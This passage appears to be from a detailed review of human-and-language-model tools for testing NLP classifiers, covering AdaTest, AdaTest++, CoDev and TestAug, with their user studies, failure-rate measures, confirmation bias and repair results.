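Participants always used AdaTest second, so some of the gain could have come from practice. With the typing tool alone, their rate was about 2.5 times as high on the second topic as on the first, which Ribeiro and Lundberg call a loose upper bound on the effect of learning. If practice explained all of that increase, AdaTest would still account for a factor of 10 / 2.5 = 4.

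This bound is generous in that participants had only five minutes of practice before first using AdaTest, but by the second topic they had spent 15 minutes on the first, including ten minutes reading successful cases in AdaTest.

But it isn't a strict bound, because what people learn may be specific to a topic. Someone who discovers in five minutes that Perspective flags a certain phrase about gun control can then use that phrase in AdaTest, but it may not help with the other side's opinions. Participants also spent twice as long with AdaTest, and if AdaTest finds failures faster as it collects more of them, the longer session would raise its average rate. Ribeiro and Lundberg could have avoided the practice problem by randomizing the order of the tools, as they did with the experts. An advantage of at least four times seems likely, but the study is weaker evidence for an advantage of ten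 times.

### Who should do the testing

Six more participants read failures written about their own side's opinions and judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting them. They approved the statements twice as often when the writer belonged to that side. For example, a progressive pretending to be a conservative was much more likely to write something that conservatives wouldn't post.

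Perspective can wrongly call a harmless statement toxic even if no one in the group would write that statement. The tester is then right to label it harmless, but it is not a valid test of how Perspective treats that group. If an outsider's cases are valid half as often as an insider's, the outsider has to find 20 failures to contribute as much as an insider who finds 10. Counting failures per minute before anyone from the group has read them would not reflect this difference.

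GPT-3 doesn't solve this problem. It can propose plenty of statements for either side, but the person selecting them has to know which ones are realistic, and the statements they accept influence what GPT-3 proposes next. A tester with a caricature in mind would therefore get more caricatured statements.

Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to find testers from each group a model could affect. Experts from every group are hard to find, so they see value in a tool that people without training can use. A company that can't recruit testers from these groups could at least ask members of each group to review the test cases, as the six raters did.

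Six raters are too few for a precise estimate. Some may also have rejected statements because they disagreed with them, but this would have lowered the approval rate for insiders' statements as well, so it doesn't easily explain the gap. The gap could be smaller for subjects other than politics, because political opponents often have distorted ideas of each other. A tester who has never stayed at a hotel, by contrast, can probably still write a believable complaint about it.

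### Translation, names and to-do items

The researchers next asked one bilingual speaker without a technical background to test two commercial systems from a large software company. One translated English into Portuguese, and the speaker looked for wrong or inconsistent grammatical gender, such as a feminine "wife" with a masculine "doctor". The other identified people's names in text, and the speaker looked for mistakes. The speaker spent 20 minutes on each task, split between AdaTest and a typing tool like Dynabench.

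With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 translation errors, against 4 without it, and 16 errors with names, against none. These counts come from one person, so they are weak evidence of what another tester would achieve, but the sentences show a difference in variety. Without AdaTest, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions. The 32 errors found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend", so they were not minor variations of the same sentence.

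The errors with names involved organizations, products and animals that the system labeled as people. One example was "Nathan the dog likes to spend time at the farm". Whether this is an error depends on how the system is used. A program that removes private information from documents might reasonably treat Nathan as a person's name, but one that counts the people in a story should not.

One product team maintained a model that matches text with videos, which had already gone through several outside reviews by people trying to make it misbehave. The team found new gender bias in one short session with AdaTest and began building test trees for all its production models. The researchers give no counts for this case.

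The other team was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". It had already used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to write extra training data to repair them. After a five-minute demonstration, two team members used AdaTest for an hour. They found faults on topics they hadn't considered, such as tasks that follow a clause with "while", and faults they thought they had repaired. For example, the model still labeled "John will wait for the decision" as a task. Their earlier name tests had left out pronouns, so they had missed that the model could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

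One of them then spent about three hours on the Debugging Loop. Teaching the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task made it label "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task too, and the next round corrected this. To compare the results with the team's earlier work, Ribeiro and Lundberg collected and labeled two new datasets from sources the team hadn't used for training. The table gives F1 scores.

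| Model | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| Baseline | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's GPT-3 data | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest data | 77.3 | 76.5 |

This is probably the paper's best evidence for AdaTest. No one chose the new examples for making a model fail, so the gains of 11.7 points on the first dataset and 10.5 on the second can't come from counting failures generously. Both sets of extra data came from GPT-3, which suggests that the difference comes from searching for failures and retesting after each repair.

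Microsoft's post compares four hours of work in AdaTest with three months of development, which overstates the tool's advantage. The three months included collecting and labeling the original training data, which the Debugging Loop mixes with its new cases, and the team had learned a lot about their model's weaknesses before using AdaTest.

### Repairs under controlled conditions

Ribeiro and Lundberg also compared AdaTest's repairs with CheckList's on RoBERTa models that detect duplicate questions or classify sentiment. For each task they chose six topics on which the model failed more than 20% of CheckList's cases. They then fine-tuned it either on 50 CheckList cases per topic or on the cases from several rounds of the Debugging Loop, which averaged 42 per topic for questions and 56 for sentiment. In the vast majority of runs, the loop's cases repaired the chosen topics and some others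 without raising any topic's failure rate above 20%, while CheckList's cases often broke other topics. After training on all six question topics, accuracy on PAWS, a set of question pairs made by scrambling words, rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with AdaTest but fell to 32.9% with CheckList. On DynaSent, a separate sentiment dataset, it rose from 62.0% to 67.0% with AdaTest and to 63.0% with CheckList. AdaTest's repairs lowered accuracy on the original validation data by a point or less. But 53.8% is barely above chance when there are two labels, and the CheckList suite can only detect damage in the topics it covers, which may be why testing with CoDev, a later tool, still found bugs after AdaTest's repairs.

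### What failures per minute leaves out

Failures per minute is a sensible measure of a tester's speed, but a tester can score well by finding one rich cluster of failures and staying there. For example, someone testing a sentiment model for eight minutes could find many failures of the same kind, all in sentences different enough to survive the removal of near-duplicates.

| Invented figures | Tester A | Tester B |
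|---|---|---|
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" and similar | 32 | 2 |
| Praise in the present tense | 0 | 2 |
| Complaints about wanting to leave | 0 | 2 |
| Sarcasm | 0 | 2 |
| Failures per minute | 4 | 1 |
| Kinds of failure | 1 | 4 |

Tester A is four times as fast, but the developers would learn more from Tester B. The large cluster helps with repairs because the Debugging Loop needs many examples, but after the first few examples it adds little to what the developers know about the model. AdaTest puts strong failures into the next prompt, which makes sessions like Tester A's more likely, although its random skipping and its penalty for similar cases work against this.

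CheckList's 2020 user study counted tests with serious failures, so a template with 198 failing sentences counted once. That is closer to counting the problems a developer needs to fix. Ribeiro and Lundberg didn't collect severity ratings in their AdaTest user studies.

An experiment in *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the rate can miss differences in breadth. The paper's tool, Weaver, uses a language model to map concepts related to a task and recommend some to test. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT detects whether a text supports or opposes feminism, or action on climate change. Each student used Weaver for one topic and the researchers' own version of AdaTest for the other. Weaver also included AdaTest's suggestions, so the main difference was the map.

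Participants found about 11 failures in 25 minutes, or 0.44 per minute, with or without Weaver. But with Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing. Without it, they increasingly returned to groups of related concepts they had already covered. Yang and colleagues expect that people with Weaver would find more failures in a longer session because the others would run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. Participants also had five minutes after testing just to list concepts for future tests, so they may not have written test cases for some of the extra concepts.

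The AdaTest studies also gave every tester a topic, and gave the experts four sample cases, which removed a large part of the work. In CheckList's 2020 study, a short list of what to test accounted for most of the increase in serious bugs found. AdaTest can suggest new topics, but the user studies did not measure how well people find them. The task-detection team found topics it had missed, which is encouraging, but there was no comparison group.

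The studies also don't show what share of all failures the testers found. Comparing what different people found on the same topic could give an estimate, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by sampling it twice and counting the animals caught both times. Suppose one tester finds 12 kinds of failure and another finds 10, including 6 (half) of the first tester's 12. If the second tester also finds half of all the kinds that exist, there are about 10 / 0.5 = 20, of which the two testers together find 16.

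This estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. Some kinds are easier to find than others, which makes testers' results overlap more and the estimated total too low. Two people using AdaTest also share a generator, so if GPT-3 rarely writes a certain kind of sentence, both will probably miss it. Still, ten experts tested the same topics, and comparing their findings would have given some idea of how much remained to be found.

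Ribeiro and Lundberg do not report how confident the target models were when they failed. With three sentiment labels, a wrong label can win with a probability just above 1/3. An operator who sends uncertain predictions to a person would catch many such errors. AdaTest lists the tests with the highest failure scores first, so the models were probably confident in many of the counted failures. AdaTest's advantage over CheckList might even be larger for confident errors, since CheckList's templates do not direct testers toward them. Counting only failures with a confidence above, say, 0.9 would have tested this.

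### Replication and maintenance

No independent team appears to have repeated either user study. Yang and colleagues come closest, but both of their conditions included AdaTest's suggestions, so their results can't show how much the suggestions add to templates or typing. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which Ribeiro and Lundberg co-wrote, extended the approach to image models, using software that retrieves pictures matching a tester's description. Ribeiro also co-wrote *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which presents a revised version of AdaTest and describes the original tool's suggestions as likely to lack diversity.

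Development of the original AdaTest software seems to have slowed since publication. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft / adatest issue stats*, an undated record of the project's activity, lists 24 merged changes in total, none in the most recent year it covers, and no active maintainers. The code is open source, so a team could still adapt it but would probably have to maintain it themselves.

The study with non-experts can't be repeated exactly after December 31, 2026, when Perspective API's toxicity service will shut down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A new study would have to use another target model, probably one that makes fewer mistakes, and AdaTest's advantage could be quite different from the fivefold and tenfold gains of 2022.

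## 2023: AdaTest++ and CoDev give the tester more control

Testers who used AdaTest found failures quickly but had little control over what GPT-3 wrote next. The software filled the prompt with saved cases, and GPT-3 wrote similar ones. Rastogi and colleagues argue that testers couldn't see what counted as similar or steer the software toward something else. For example, a tester who had saved five complaints about pizza and wanted complaints about waiters had to write a few of those first.

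Testers also couldn't tell when they had covered a topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when new failures became hard to find. That could mean few failures remained, or that GPT-3 kept generating the same kinds of sentences.

Ribeiro helped design two tools in 2023 that address these complaints. AdaTest++, by Rastogi and colleagues, mainly lets testers tell the tool what they want. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes CoDev, which mainly helps testers find what they have missed.

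### Requests in plain words

AdaTest++ adds a box where testers can type requests to the generator, such as "Write sentences about friendship". They can still ask for variations on saved cases, as in AdaTest. Rastogi and colleagues expected GPT-3's own suggestions to lack diversity. With the box, a tester who notices a gap can ask for sentences that fill it.

The software also keeps the topic tree on the screen, with the number of passing and failing cases beside each topic. AdaTest had folders but no such overview.

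The third change adds a "Not sure" label to AdaTest's "pass" and "fail". People's idea of what they are labeling tends to change as they see more examples, so a tester who must decide at once may label similar sentences differently at the start and end of a session. AdaTest++ puts the "Not sure" cases in a separate folder, where the tester can compare them later.

Because writing a good request takes practice, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers, who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, test a sentiment model with an early version of the tool. Some of their requests came from what they already knew. One researcher remembered that models have trouble with negation, and another asked for controversial topics from Reddit. Other requests came from a surprising failure. After the model labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited"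 positive, one researcher guessed that it would mislabel any sentence with a cheerful first half and a disappointing second half.

Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five requests that testers can pick from a menu and edit.

| Request, with gaps for the tester to fill | Use in the interviews |
|---|---|
| Write a test that is [type or style] and refers to [subject] | Stereotypes about religion |
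| Write a test using the phrase [phrase] that is [type or style], such as [example] | Praise without obviously positive words, such as "She navigates competing interests" |
| Write a test using the template [sentence with a gap], such as [example] | "The employee gives their best effort but", followed by a mild fault |
| Write tests similar to the selected tests | Variations on failures that the tester picks |
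| Give a list of the different types of tests in [area] | A list of ethnicities |

The third request is similar to a CheckList template, except that the tester describes what belongs in the gap and the generator produces the words.

The topic tree shows only the topics a tester has already opened. To show people what they haven't thought of, Yang and colleagues had their tool Weaver ask a language model 25 standard kinds of question about a subject, such as what types of it exist and what motivates it. They compared the resulting maps with lists of concepts that people had drawn up for four tasks, and on average the maps contained 91% of the listed concepts. The maps tended to miss very specific concepts, such as old photos in hateful memes, and combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. The comparison can't reveal concepts missing from both the lists and the maps.

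### Six practitioners, half an hour each

Rastogi and colleagues then gave the finished tool to six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias about people's identity, starting from 13 ready-made topics such as age and religion. The other three started from two sample failures and looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, the same model that wrote their test cases. Everyone had 30 minutes.

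| Average per person | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked "fail" | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Cases marked "pass" | 24 | 21.3 |
| Cases marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Failures the person wrote without the generator | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from variations on saved cases | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from the request templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Rastogi and colleagues report a rate of 0.83 failures per minute, though the averages in the table give 0.79. Participants found about 80% of the failures in the sentiment task using the generator, and 64% in the question-answering task. They created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped, so more testers would probably have found more topics.

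Using GPT-3 both to write the questions and to answer them worked because writing a question is easier than answering it. One participant asked the generator for questions that demand proof of a known fact. When asked to prove that the Earth is round, the bot answered that there was no scientific proof and that the evidence came from "ancient myths and legends". GPT-3 could help expose this error without knowing the right answer because the participant knew it.

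The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AdaTest++ is better than AdaTest. Rastogi and colleagues describe the rate at which participants found failures as comparable to the rates in earlier studies, which they report as 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest. But testers in those studies had a specific topic and starting cases, while participants in this study had to decide more for themselves.

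The counts also depend on how each participant labeled the answers. The instructions for the question-answering task defined a failure as an answer that is very likely false, but Rastogi and colleagues' list of failures includes the bot's reply that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which is an opinion. A similar reply, that the Alps are the most popular place to ski, was listed under "not sure". Counting near-duplicates, which Ribeiro and Lundberg removed, could also have raised the rate.

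*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of a different tool. In it, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with help from language models and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first. On average, 14.2% of a student's messages made the chatbot fail with help, compared with 4.0% without. Students also tried more kinds of attack with help, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But 35 of the 71 caused no failures in either session. The assistants proposed messages, flagged failures and drafted reports all at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the proposals, the part most like AdaTest++.

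### Looking for evidence in one direction

Once testers could tell the generator what they wanted, they often showed confirmation bias by asking for cases that would support what they already suspected. One participant in the AdaTest++ study suspected that the sentiment service was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences showing bias against them. Rastogi and colleagues note that the participant should also have looked for unbiased sentences about Mormons. A sentence that insults Mormons is negative, so a negative label on it is not evidence that the service is biased.

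Two participants in the question-answering task suspected that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, and didn't save the arithmetic questions it got right. Their topic trees would therefore have made the bot look worse at arithmetic than it was.

Suppose a tester finds that a model wrongly labels 8 of 10 neutral sentences about Mormons as negative. If it also gets 8 of 10 wrong when the sentences mention Lutherans instead, the fault concerns religion in general, or perhaps the wording. If it gets all 10 right for Lutherans, the tester has good evidence of a problem specific to Mormons. A tester who tries only the sentences about Mormons can't distinguish these cases, and could lead the developers to work on the wrong problem.

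A sentence that the model gets wrong is a real failure, whatever the tester believes about its cause. The bias causes harm when the tester describes the fault, decides which topics are finished and chooses the data for a repair. Ribeiro and Lundberg's retrained model, which called almost every statement about immigration neutral, had learned from one-sided examples.

Language models have a similar habit. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a task from human psychology, in which they had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and being told whether each one fitted. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the guess is "even numbers that go up by two", then 8, 10, 12 fits both, and only a set such as 1, 2, 3 can expose the mistake. The models often proposed sets that fitted their guess. Instructions encouraging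 them to look for counterexamples raised the share of rules they found from 42% to 56% on average. A tester could presumably give a generator the same kind of instruction, though these experiments didn't involve testing software.

Suggestions can also narrow a tester's ideas. In Park and colleagues' study, six students said their later messages resembled the assistant's. Many also accepted its judgments. The assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 messages, and students recorded the same category of failure for 96% of those. The study counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful, so many of the flags were probably false alarms, unless the two counts define a failure differently. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

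### How CoDev finds what the tester missed

CoDev gives the tester a second judgment that they can dispute. Khani and Ribeiro use "concept" for a rule about a class of inputs, such as "religion does not connote sentiment", under which "I'm Muslim" is neutral. Nobody can list every sentence the rule covers, so they assume that a tester can look at a sentence and decide whether it belongs to the concept and what its label should be.

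The software trains two models. The global model is the one the developers want to improve, and it has to handle every input. The local model is a cheap one that learns a single concept from a few examples. The process runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a few labeled examples of the concept.
2. The software trains the local model on these examples alone. The global model starts from the original training data and any concepts that testers have already added.
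3. The software puts some of the saved examples in a prompt, favoring those on which the two models disagree, and GPT-3 writes new ones.
4. The software picks a batch of the new sentences, again favoring disagreement. The tester rejects those outside the concept and labels the rest.
5. After several batches, the software updates both models with the new labels and returns to step 3. It stops after a round that adds no new cases.

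One user started with three examples on Islam, including "Alice practices Islam" as neutral and "Lewis is a terrorist" as negative. The global model already labeled all three correctly, so a tester trying a few sentences by hand might have stopped there. In the first round, the models disagreed on "Alice practices Islam daily", which the global model labeled negative. The user labeled it neutral, which corrected a fault in the global model. The models also disagreed on "Alice is a radical Islamist", which the local model labeled neutral. The user agreed with the global model, so this label corrected the local model.

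AdaTest gives each proposal its topic's expectation, while CoDev's local model predicts a label for each sentence, so one concept can contain both neutral and negative sentences. The tester still decides the final labels.

The disagreement score is the absolute difference between the two models' outputs. Suppose the local model gives each of two sentences a 0.05 probability of being negative, while the global model gives the first 0.55 and the second 0.95. The scores are 0.50 and 0.90, so, other things equal, the tester is more likely to see the second sentence, where the global model is confidently wrong. The common practice of labeling the least confident predictions would favor the first sentence and might never reach the second.

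The method misses errors that both models share. Khani and Ribeiro's software therefore also shows some sentences on which the models agree, though less often as the local model improves. Concepts added by other people can also expose shared errors. For example, if only bananas were yellow, both models could recognize bananas by color and never disagree. When someone adds corn, the global model has to learn another way to recognize bananas, and it then disagrees with the local model, which still relies on color.

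After each new concept, CoDev compares the updated global model with the local models for earlier concepts, much as programmers rerun old tests after a change. Users label more examples only where the models newly disagree. CoDev also treats the original training data as a concept, with the original model as its local model.

This gives the tester a definite stopping rule, which AdaTest lacked, but the rule applies only to sentences that GPT-3 writes. Khani and Ribeiro point out that the generator must be able to move from any part of the concept to any other, one prompt at a time. If it never writes questions in dialect, for example, the models' agreement is not evidence about how they handle dialect.

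### A worked example with three numbers

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the method with a simple model. Each input is a list of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, where training sets the weights θ. When several sets of weights fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The concept covers inputs where x₁ = x₂.

The tester supplies one example, (1, 1, 0) with the correct output 2. To fit it, the weights must satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, and θ₃ can be anything. The local model uses the smallest weights that fit, (1, 1, 0).

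The original training data contain one example, (0, 1, 1), also with the output 2. The global model must fit both examples, so θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 2. If θ₂ = t, the other two weights both equal 2 − t, and the sum of squares is

2(2 − t)² + t².

This is smallest when 6t = 8, so t = 4/3 and the global model's weights are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

Both models give the right answer on the tester's example, and they agree on any input of the form (a, a, 0), so checking more of those inputs would not reveal a problem. But the input (0, 0, 1) also belongs to the concept. The local model predicts 0 for it and the global model predicts 2/3. The software shows this input to the tester.

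If the tester answers 0, the global model was wrong. The new example forces θ₃ = 0, and the other two equations then give the weights (0, 2, 0). These differ from the local model's (1, 1, 0), but the two models make the same prediction whenever x₁ = x₂. If the tester answers 2/3 instead, the local model was wrong. Its weights become (1, 1, 2/3), and the models agree again.

One label was enough here. Khani and Ribeiro prove an upper limit on the number of such disagreements, assuming that anything the tester's examples leave unexplored has no effect. The limit depends roughly on how many unexplored directions inside the concept partly overlap with the original data. In this example it is one. They call their theory limited, and a neural network that reads sentences is far more complicated, so the limit is not an estimate of how many sentences a real tester would have to label.

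### Bugs that AdaTest had left behind

Khani and Ribeiro tested CoDev on a RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions with 92.2% validation accuracy. They started CoDev from the AdaTest data for the six concepts that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired with AdaTest. In each concept, CoDev soon revealed about five more kinds of bug, with many failures of each.

Some bugs came from shortcuts. The model had learned from the AdaTest cases that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming a person "who is not negative", but it now also treated becoming "a mysterious person" and becoming "someone with no mystery" as duplicates. Other bugs came from learning too narrowly. For example, the model didn't treat becoming blind and losing one's physical vision as duplicates.

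Testing with AdaTest had therefore stopped too early. The experiment doesn't show that CoDev finds more bugs per hour, because CoDev started with the AdaTest cases and added more work. A new tester using AdaTest might have found some of the same bugs.

Khani and Ribeiro next tested whether teaching a model one concept damages another. They chose two pairs of concepts that seemed likely to affect each other. For each tool, they trained one model on the original concept and another on both concepts, generated new questions about the original concept, and labeled 50 cases where the two models disagreed.

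| Of 50 disagreements | CoDev | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: broken by the new concept | 7 | 24 |
| First pair: fixed by the new concept | 5 | 2 |
| Second pair: broken by the new concept | 9 | 18 |
| Second pair: fixed by the new concept | 20 | 18 |

The first pair combined antonyms with modifiers such as "accredited", and the second combined synonyms with phrases such as "less". AdaTest's data broke many more cases in both pairs. The gap is about four times its standard error in the first pair and about twice its standard error in the second. Two hand-picked pairs can't show how common such damage is. The counts are also shares of the disagreements, so they don't show how often the models disagreed.

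The rows don't add up to 50 because Khani and Ribeiro left out cases that were invalid, off topic or unclear. Each pair of questions has only two possible answers, so if two models disagree on a valid case, one must be right. Khani and Ribeiro therefore seem to have left out 38 of CoDev's 50 cases in the first pair, compared with 24 of AdaTest's. CoDev's search may have found harder cases, or GPT-3 may have written worse questions.

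### Starting from misleading examples

To simulate a tester whose first examples all support a fixed idea, Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev with ten Amazon reviews that mentioned "battery life" or "my skin". All the battery reviews were positive and all the skin reviews were negative. CoDev then ran for five rounds of ten new examples each.

In this test, a RoBERTa model did the labeling in place of a human tester. It was trained on one-star and five-star reviews and was right on 98.6% of its validation data. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the same number of random reviews with the same bias. The table shows accuracy in percent.

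| Model | Reviews with the bias | All battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| With more biased reviews | 98.6 | 80.7 |
| With CoDev | 94.9 | 94.5 |

The model trained on additional biased reviews presumably learned to predict sentiment from a review's subject, which works perfectly on the biased reviews but fails on positive reviews of skin cream. A developer whose held-out data had the same bias would have chosen this model over CoDev's.

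CoDev did better because its two models had learned different things. The local model was trained on only the ten starting examples, so it could easily learn the rule that reviews mentioning skin are negative. The base model had learned from reviews containing the word "install", which gave it no basis for that rule. The two models therefore disagreed on praise for skin products, and GPT-3 began to write examples without the bias. The tester doesn't have to think to look for counterexamples, which is useful if confirmation bias is as common as the AdaTest++ study suggests. CoDev would work less well if the base model shared the tester's bias.

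The comparison is easy to win, since a person collecting reviews would probably find one from a happy customer eventually. The labeler's outputs were also unusually clear-cut, because it was trained only on extremely positive or extremely negative reviews.

Other experiments left out GPT-3 and selected examples from a pool of existing text. When a model learned two concepts in natural language inference, average accuracy was 91.9% with selection by disagreement, 91.6% with the standard method of selecting the least confident predictions, and 89.6% with random selection. For four kinds of product review, the figures were 88.2%, 87.9% and 87.6%. Disagreement beat the standard method by only 0.3 points in both cases, so most of CoDev's benefit in the other tests may come from combining disagreement with a generator that can write sentences no pool contains.

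### Cases the testers could not label

Four people, three of them with no knowledge of AI, tried CoDev on concepts they chose themselves. Each worked through five to seven rounds on sentiment or toxicity. Khani and Ribeiro call the study "very small" and draw only qualitative conclusions in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, a later version of the CoDev paper that renames the tool CoAlign.

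For all four users, the disagreements at first exposed clear mistakes in one model or the other. Later disagreements moved toward the edge of the concept, until the users no longer knew the right answer. The user who began with "Alice practices Islam" ended with sentences such as "Alice prays for ISIS". Someone testing a toxicity model on gender began with "I'm a man" and reached "Men have caused most of the wars".

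Khani and Ribeiro interpret this as success because only unclear cases remained. That is plausible, but the users might also have been tired, or GPT-3 might have written sentences too short to judge. "Alice prays for ISIS" could mean that she supports the group or that she prays for its members to change, and a longer text would probably show which she meant.

Either way, the pilot conflicts with the method's assumption that the tester can label any sentence correctly. Every failure count in behavioral testing depends on a similar assumption. If the tester has no answer for a sentence, the model can't be wrong about it, and a failure rate that includes such sentences partly measures the tester's guesses. Human judgment is still a good standard for sentences like "Alice practices Islam daily", but it becomes a weaker one as tools get better at finding sentences at the edge of a concept, which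 is what tools that search for disagreement are designed to do.

The four users apparently didn't know the limits of their concepts until they saw the sentences, and Rastogi and colleagues expected people's criteria to shift during a session. Early labels may therefore conflict with later ones, and testers who change their minds about a kind of sentence should recheck the earlier cases before retraining a model on them.

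Several cases that AdaTest++ participants marked "not sure" show gaps in the task. One was "She is an illegal immigrant", which the sentiment service labeled negative. The sentence states a fact, but "illegal immigrant" can be an insult, and the instructions didn't specify whether to judge the fact or the wording. Another was a question that gave 18 as the product of 2 and 8 and 27 as the product of 3 and 8, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic, but the pattern in the question leads to 36. Participants marked about 13% of saved cases "not sure" in the question-answering task and about 3% in the sentiment task, perhaps because a free-form answer can be partly right in more ways than a label can.

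A tester can keep these cases out of the failure rate and still learn from them. The tester can set a weaker expectation, such as requiring only that the model not call "Alice prays for ISIS" positive, or ask whoever is responsible for the product to choose a rule. "Men have caused most of the wars" might count as toxic at a company whose moderators remove sweeping accusations against a sex, while a history forum might decide it isn't toxic.

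Two testers who confidently disagree pose a different problem from one tester who is unsure. If one insists that a sentence is toxic and the other that it is harmless, more examples from each will only pull the model back and forth. Khani and Ribeiro assume that no such disagreements exist and address only interference between concepts, which more data can fix. CoDev can reveal disagreements, and they suggest handling them through discussion, a vote or a model that reflects more than one view, but they offer no method for choosing among these.

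## 2022 to 2026: test cases for classifiers written by language models

Testing a classifier requires choosing what to test, writing the cases, and deciding whether each case belongs in the test and has the right expected label. People using CheckList do all three, with some help from RoBERTa's word suggestions. AdaTest, AdaTest++ and CoDev used GPT-3 to do most of the writing, but a person accepted or rejected its proposals. Several other research groups have tried to remove the human reviewer or show them far fewer cases.

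*TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to write cases from a person's examples and a trained classifier to remove the invalid ones. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) applies a similar design to hate speech. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find sentences that people can turn into templates. In *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the most automated of these tools, language models choose the tests as well as write them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) uses a language model to edit real texts in ways that should leave the label unchanged.

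| Tool or study | Who chooses what to test | Who writes the cases | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestAug | people, from CheckList's tests | GPT-3 | a classifier trained on people's judgments |
| GPT-HateCheck | people, from HateCheck's tests | GPT-3.5 | an entailment model |
| SYNTHEVAL | people, after reading sentences on which two models disagree | people, as templates | people |
| AutoTestForge | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 | the same models, with RoBERTa | a vote of five classifiers |
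| Chen and Besenk | people choose the kind of edit; software picks the word | gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | an entailment model and a fluency score |

### More cases from a person's examples

In TestAug, a person picks a behavior from CheckList's published tests. The software sends GPT-3 a description of the behavior, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and a few of CheckList's sentences, such as "No one enjoys that pilot." GPT-3 might then write "No one appreciates that air traffic controller." If a noun, verb or adjective in the new sentence also appears in one of the examples, the software replaces it with a slot, which turns the sentence into a template. For instance, if "appreciates" appears in one of the examples, it becomes a slot for any positive verb.

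Yang and colleagues started with 292 sentiment sentences and 29 templates and obtained 3,275 new sentences and 1,441 new templates. In equal-sized samples from the two suites, TestAug's sentences were more varied than CheckList's, with 480 distinct grammatical patterns compared with 84.

Some of GPT-3's cases were wrong. For a test that required the first sentence to entail the second, it produced "Joe isn't at the party" and "Joe is at the party". Two of the researchers therefore judged 30 to 50 cases for each behavior. If at least 90% were valid (80% for natural language inference), they accepted GPT-3's cases for that behavior without training a classifier. Otherwise they kept generating cases until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, and trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell them apart. The classifiers were right on at least 90% of cases for sentiment and duplicate questions,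 and on at least 80% for inference, excluding some abilities that fell short.

Yang and colleagues write that their framework "guarantees the correctness" of the cases, but a filter that is right 90% of the time can't guarantee that. Even a few invalid cases that pass the filter can matter, because they make up a larger share of the cases the target model appears to fail. Suppose GPT-3 writes 1,000 cases, 200 of them with the wrong label, and the target model labels 95% of all sentences correctly. If the filter is right on 90% of both the valid and the invalid cases, it passes 720 valid cases and 20 invalid ones. The target model would then appear to fail about 55 cases, and about 19 of those would be invalid.

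| Invented figures | Real failures | Spurious failures | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| Filter right on 90% of cases | 36 | 19 | 35% |
| Filter right on 98% of cases | 39 | 4 | 9% |

The 90% filter removes most of the spurious failures, but about one in three of the remaining failures would still be a mistake in the test. The filter also discards four real failures, assuming that its mistakes are independent of the target model's. An odd phrase that confuses a RoBERTa sentiment classifier may well confuse a RoBERTa filter too, and the filter would then discard more real failures.

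To compare TestAug with CheckList, the researchers mixed the two suites and set aside a common test set. They then trained one copy of each target model on the rest of CheckList's cases and another on the rest of TestAug's, and judged the suites by how often each copy failed on the common set. The copy trained on TestAug's cases failed less often for all ten models. BERT's failure rate on duplicate questions fell from 36.0% to 6.2% with CheckList's cases and to 0.5% with TestAug's. On sentiment, it fell from 33.9% to 9.0% with CheckList's cases and to 8.3% with TestAug's. For all four sentiment models, the difference between the two suites was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

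This comparison measures how well each suite repairs a model, not how many new failures it finds. It also favors the larger suite, which supplies more training data and more of the common test set. If TestAug's suite was larger, as seems likely, the copies of the model trained on it were also tested on sentences more like their training data. The result for duplicate questions is large enough that some of it is probably real, since templates that vary little besides people's names would teach a model little about other sentences.

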